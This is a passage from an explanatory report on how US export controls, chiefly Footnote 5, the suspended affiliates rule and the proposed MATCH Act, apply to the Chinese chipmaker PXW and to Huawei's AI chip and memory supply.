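The second test is very broad because modern chipmaking tools contain chips, and nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment. BIS therefore told suppliers to treat even a single chip inside a tool as a warning sign that the rule applies, and to resolve the question before shipping. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the component-based test as a new approach for such rules.

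The machine with 18% US content almost certainly comes under the EAR if PXW is the buyer, and so would one with 1%. But it may not need a licence. Under Footnote 5, that also depends on the type of tool, where it is shipped from and where the supplier's parent company has its headquarters.

BIS largely exempts a list of countries that have the legal power to impose their own controls on chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands are on the list, but South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not. The table below applies the rule to two types of tool. One, which the EAR classify as 3B993, is more sensitive and can help make advanced chips but also has older uses. The other, in the broader class 3B994, is designed for volume production.

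| Supplier's headquarters and shipping point | Volume-production tool (3B994) | More sensitive tool (3B993) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, shipping from Japan | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese company, shipping from Japan | No licence | Licence |
| South Korean company, shipping from South Korea | No licence | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Dutch company, shipping from Singapore | No licence | Licence |
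| Taiwanese company, shipping from Taiwan | Licence | Licence |

These results assume that the tool is subject to the EAR only because of Footnote 5. A Japanese machine with more than 25% controlled US content would still need a licence under PXW's original entry. A separate rule covers the most advanced tools going to any buyer in China, again with exemptions for allied countries.

Footnote 5 therefore closed the gap for a Taiwanese toolmaker but not for a Japanese or Dutch one shipping from its own country. The exception is large because Japan and the Netherlands have some of the world's most important toolmakers, including ASML. Whether PXW can buy from them depends mainly on Japanese and Dutch export licences.

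BIS explained that, under the rule, moving a tool from a Chinese warehouse to a fab does not count as a new transfer if that fab was the intended user when the tool was exported. A company that had stocked up before the deadline could therefore keep installing those tools. In October, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had complained that long negotiations with allies were giving Huawei time to stockpile.

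BIS also exempted companies with footnote 5 from the main licence requirement for advanced fabs in the October 2022 rules, because their own entries already require a licence. For most tools, a supplier to PXW now checks PXW's entry first instead of trying to find out which process node the plant runs.

### The suspended affiliates rule

BIS's latest major change to chip controls, in November 2026, did little to change PXW's access to tools. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the rule's main changes, which concern data centres, exports of advanced chips, foundries' checks on chip designers, and the repeal of an earlier AI rule. A suspended rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies could matter more to PXW.

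The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the companies named on it. A listed company's subsidiary could buy American goods without a special licence, although the connection might be a warning sign. The US Treasury, by contrast, extends its sanctions to companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains.

On 29 September 2025 BIS adopted a similar 50% test, known as the affiliates rule, which took effect at once. Under the rule, a foreign company at least half owned by one or more listed companies faces the same restrictions as its listed owner, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One Year Suspension of End User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. After trade talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, China suspended new restrictions on exports of rare earths and magnets, and BIS suspended the affiliates rule, the National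 Law Review reported. A Federal Register notice (2025) set the suspension to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

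Even then, the rule would not automatically cover PXW's sister firms, because it extends restrictions only from an owner to the companies it owns. Suppose SZMIIG owns all of PXW and all of a new chipmaker, and PXW owns no shares in the new company. BIS has listed PXW, but it did not list SZMIIG in either the 2022 or the 2024 notice. Unless BIS lists SZMIIG or another company in the chain of owners, the 50% rule would not cover the new chipmaker.

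Huawei's reported influence over PXW would not trigger the rule either. Huawei is on the Entity List, so a company would face restrictions if Huawei held half its shares. But most of the reported ties between Huawei and PXW are not shareholdings.

In its 2024 guidance, BIS told suppliers to look more closely at a new customer if its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed company, or if it wants a tool designed for a customer that is now listed. These warning signs could apply to a new SZMIIG chipmaker that shared managers with PXW. They require the supplier to investigate before shipping but do not put the new company under PXW's licence requirement.

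## PXW in the dispute over AI chips and export controls

### What PXW is known to make

There is no public evidence that PXW has made an AI chip, and nobody appears to have traced any commercial chip to its plant. The company planned to start at 28 nm in 2025. The most specific later account is from Nikkei Asia, which reported in February 2026 that PXW had become a key research base for Huawei, with pilot lines for test production. A pilot line runs small batches of wafers so that engineers can work out a process before a full-size factory adopts it. The article, which KrASIA republished as *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, groups PXW with Huawei-linked chipmakers that were "gearing up" to make chips for AI data centres. It cites unnamed sources and gives no process node, product or volume for PXW.

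In May 2025, the Financial Times described a 7 nm line intended for phone processors and Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The line was at Huawei's own plant in Guanlan, not at PXW. Accounts differ on how far along it was. heise online wrote that the plant had gone into operation, but the Financial Times wrote in its opening sentence, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, that Huawei was "building" the line. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) also described a line under construction.

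A Reuters report from March 2026 gives some reason to doubt that PXW had reached 7 nm in volume. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was preparing 7 nm production in Shanghai with Huawei's help, and only SMIC had reached 7 nm before it, according to The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*. The reporters may not have known what PXW was doing. Hua Hong is still a useful comparison because its Shanghai plant already made 22 and 28 nm chips, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, yet it expected to start with only several thousand 7 nm wafers a month.

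The evidence that PXW bought machines is firmer. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, draws on sales data from the five largest makers of chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. PXW was a top customer of two of the five between 2022 and 2024. The committee did not say which two, how much PXW spent, or whether the orders came before or after the US listing in December 2022. It also wrote that PXW focuses on advanced logic chips, such as those used for AI, but named no product or node.

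### Who makes Huawei's AI chips

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei outsourced all its high-volume chip production to SMIC, including Ascend processors and Kirin phone chips. Nikkei Asia's sources later said that the newest Ascend chips used N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports a teardown that found N+3 in a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030.

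Much of the earlier supply of Ascend dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) came from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that this stock lasted through 2024 and 2025.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output differ by a factor of four. The House committee cited a US government assessment of no more than 200,000 Ascend chips and press reports of about 250,000. SemiAnalysis put the figure at 805,000, of which 653,000 were the 910C, then Huawei's most powerful model. The estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis counted chips built from TSMC dies, while the government figure covered chips that Huawei was making domestically. None of these estimates attributes any production to PXW.

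### What 20,000 wafers could yield

PXW could still matter if it ran its plant at 7 nm and reached its planned capacity of 20,000 wafers. The company never said what period that figure covers.

Suppose the plant made dies of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size reported for the Ascend 910B. A common approximation for the number that fit on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

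Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the area of the die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, about 106. The second subtracts about 26 for the incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves 80. If 20% to 40% of those work, each wafer yields 16 to 32 good dies.

| Capacity and process | Good dies a year at 20% yield | Good dies a year at 40% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm | 3.8 million | 7.7 million |
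| 20,000 wafers a year at 7 nm | 320,000 | 640,000 |
| Either capacity at 28 nm | None | None |

The 910C contains two such dies, so the monthly reading would allow about 1.9 to 3.8 million processors a year. The last row is zero because a 28 nm process cannot make features small enough for the chip.

The top row would require a very large expansion. Nikkei Asia's sources put China's entire output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, in early 2026, and said the country wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. By that estimate, PXW alone would have had to match China's existing output. SemiAnalysis had a much higher baseline, with SMIC alone able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, but PXW would still have had to add nearly half that amount.

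The report of pilot lines fits the annual reading better. If PXW does run pilot lines, wafer counts could also understate its importance, because Huawei could move a process developed there to a larger factory. No source reports that Huawei has done so.

### Why memory may run out first

An AI processor spends much of its time fetching data, so it needs very fast memory beside the logic dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this by stacking memory chips and connecting them vertically. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about eight stacks for each 910C. The number of finished processors is therefore limited by whichever is smaller:

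- the number of good dies divided by two
- the number of HBM stacks divided by eight

Once the HBM stacks run out, making more logic wafers won't produce more finished AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls on HBM in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Once the stockpile was used up, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM.

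SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors. It thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million processors with unlimited memory. In the lowest monthly scenario for PXW, 3.8 million good dies would need about 15 million stacks, more than seven times CXMT's expected output.

Huawei's position in 2026 looks better than that forecast suggested. Its Ascend 950PR entered mass production in March, according to The Next Web (2026), and Huawei had orders for nearly 800,000 of the new chips that year, on top of a similar volume of older ones. The total of about 1.6 million is more than five times SemiAnalysis's estimate, though it counts orders and plans rather than deliveries. Memory may explain part of the difference. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the Chinese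 site Mydrivers, reports that the 950 uses HBM Huawei developed itself. Huawei would still need a factory to produce that memory in quantity, and the DRAM plant it is reportedly planning with SwaySure was only a proposal in July 2026.

Huawei planned to release another version, the 950DT, in 2026. By 2031, it aims to reach a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, using design methods it calls the Tau Scaling Law and LogicFolding. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, thought the presentation raised more questions than it answered. For now, Huawei and SMIC are about five years behind TSMC, according to *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), a Bloomberg article published by Fortune.

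### The case against listing fabs one by one

The SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) used PXW to argue that the Entity List is too easy to get around. Satellite imagery showed Pengjin High-Tech building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pengjin was a start-up working with gallium nitride, a material used in power and radio chips. It was not on the Entity List at the time, so it could import nearly all advanced Western tools, including those needed for 7 nm logic.

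The location, the construction and Pengjin's legal status are observations, but Patel and colleagues infer that Pengjin would share its tools with PXW. They cite no example of a machine, wafer or engineer moving between the two plants. They compare the site to a pair of SMIC fabs, one on the US Entity List and one free to import many tools, where an overhead track makes sharing easy by carrying wafers between the buildings. At PXW, their only evidence is that the plants are close together, which could also result from a city putting its chip plants on the same industrial estate.

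Their spending figure is also an estimate. They calculated that the Huawei network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The estimate depends on which companies are counted in the network and doesn't include a separate figure for PXW. The House committee's later data make heavy spending plausible, since SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. Those toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in their 2024 financial years, so $7.3 billion would be about a fifth of the total.

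The committee's figures for Lam are better evidence of the problem than the Pengjin image. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million. Over the same period, its sales to all companies under restrictions as of February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The growth must therefore have come from companies the United States had not yet restricted. The committee thought these companies might be substitutes for the earlier customers. It did not accuse Lam of breaking any law.

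Patel and colleagues proposed treating all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because they assumed nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in China. They also proposed cutting the US-content threshold from 25% to zero, so that a Dutch or Japanese machine with any American content would need a US licence before it could go to a restricted buyer.

A zero threshold would stop a Japanese toolmaker from selling freely to PXW, but the same company could still sell to Pengjin while Pengjin was unlisted. Stopping those sales would require a countrywide rule or much faster listings. Patel and colleagues wanted monthly updates to the list that took account of which fabs were neighbours. Footnote 5, which BIS added to PXW's entry five weeks after their report, tightened the content rule, but largely exempted tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands.

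Patel and colleagues acknowledged that a zero threshold had drawbacks. They expected allies, especially the Netherlands, to resent it, and China to respond severely, because it could cripple China's existing advanced fabs within six months. They also expected foreign toolmakers to try to design American parts out of their machines, but considered this effectively impossible even in the medium term. The United States might also lose data that installed tools send back to their makers. They thought these drawbacks were worth accepting if AI was going to transform society in the next decade. Someone who expects less from AI, or who thinks memory will hold Huawei back anyway, has less reason to accept them.

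### Lost sales, foreign rivals and self-sufficiency

American toolmakers had allies in Congress. In 2024 Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren, both from California, warned the Commerce Department that some companies were at risk of a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues called the warning absurd. They pointed to the toolmakers' near-record revenue and rising profit margins during two years of controls, and to a remark by Applied Materials' finance chief that tools barred from China would be shipped elsewhere.

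The revenue figures don't show how the toolmakers would cope with a ban, because they reflect a buying rush. Patel and colleagues say that China was the main reason margins rose, and that Chinese companies were buying heavily in case the rules tightened. China supplied 39% of the five toolmakers' revenue in 2024. The executives' comments are more relevant, but executives have reason to reassure investors on earnings calls and to alarm lawmakers.

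The toolmakers have better evidence for their complaint that foreign rivals take the sales they lose. The House committee found that the three American companies' sales to Chinese customers already under restrictions fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 ASML sold such customers $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies, but ASML was taking little business from them because it mostly sells lithography machines that no American company makes. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's US unit, welcomed more coordination between Washington and Tokyo and said the industry's China sales had started to fall in 2025.

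Patel and colleagues accepted that banning only American tools would backfire where a good foreign alternative existed. They expected Chinese suppliers to win the business for simpler tools whatever the United States did.

Others object that controls push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument about AI chips in 2025, and some evidence from chip manufacturing supports it. An executive at a Chinese chip designer told Nikkei Asia that companies that once used TSMC or Samsung by default had all turned to domestic manufacturers. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023.

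The House committee replied that China's ambition to make its own tools predated the broad controls. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap already called for domestic immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Both accounts can be true, because the controls gave Chinese fabs a new reason to accept local tools they might otherwise have rejected. The committee also argued that wider controls would slow Chinese toolmakers by reducing the number of fabs that could buy their machines and help improve them. According to Patel and colleagues, fabs help by placing Chinese tools beside foreign ones and running the same experiments on both.

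Patel and colleagues, like the committee, thought the existing controls had slowed China but were too easy to evade or too loosely applied. The committee noted that advanced logic capacity had grown only a little since the United States listed SMIC in 2020. It also found that BIS had approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and denied only 22. SMIC's listing had less strict licence terms than PXW's, so these approvals are weak evidence of how BIS has treated PXW's suppliers.

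### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The House committee's October 2025 report names PXW several times and calls it "a major Huawei fab". Two of the report's nine recommendations would affect PXW most. One would bar all allied toolmakers from supplying restricted Chinese companies, and the United States would extend its own rules if diplomacy failed. The other would apply export controls to tools sold anywhere in China, potentially including every machine able to process 300 mm wafers. Restricted companies would then gain nothing by ordering through an unlisted neighbour, but the controls would also hurt plants that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

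The main bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, does not name PXW. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April. It would give allied governments 150 days to match US controls, which could be extended by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on their tools, including those with any US content. The bill would also block servicing at the plants it covers, where complex tools need regular maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* singled out the servicing clause as critical.

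As introduced, the bill could cover PXW in several ways. It applies to plants in China that make advanced-node chips, and to any plant "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei. To use either provision, US officials would need evidence of what PXW makes or who directs it.

A third provision of the bill, which would be much easier to apply, covers any plant that is or ever has been under common ownership with a Chinese maker of chipmaking tools. SZMIIG owned PXW when PXW was founded, and it also founded the toolmaker SiCarrier. If SZMIIG controlled both companies at the same time, PXW would be covered even if it made only 28 nm chips and had no dealings with Huawei. The provision could also cover SZMIIG's other chip plants without listing each one separately.

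The bill's Senate sponsors had this kind of gap in mind. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes front companies and subsidiaries as a way around controls on individual firms. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that supporters also wanted to stop companies from buying tools for older plants and moving them to advanced ones.

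The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, The Next Web reported. By then, an amendment had narrowed the country-wide ban to deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The bill still named Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and Yangtze Memory, and covered their subsidiaries and affiliates. Huawei has no documented shareholding in PXW, so PXW's treatment would depend on how officials defined an affiliate and whether the final text kept the provisions on common ownership and direction by Huawei.
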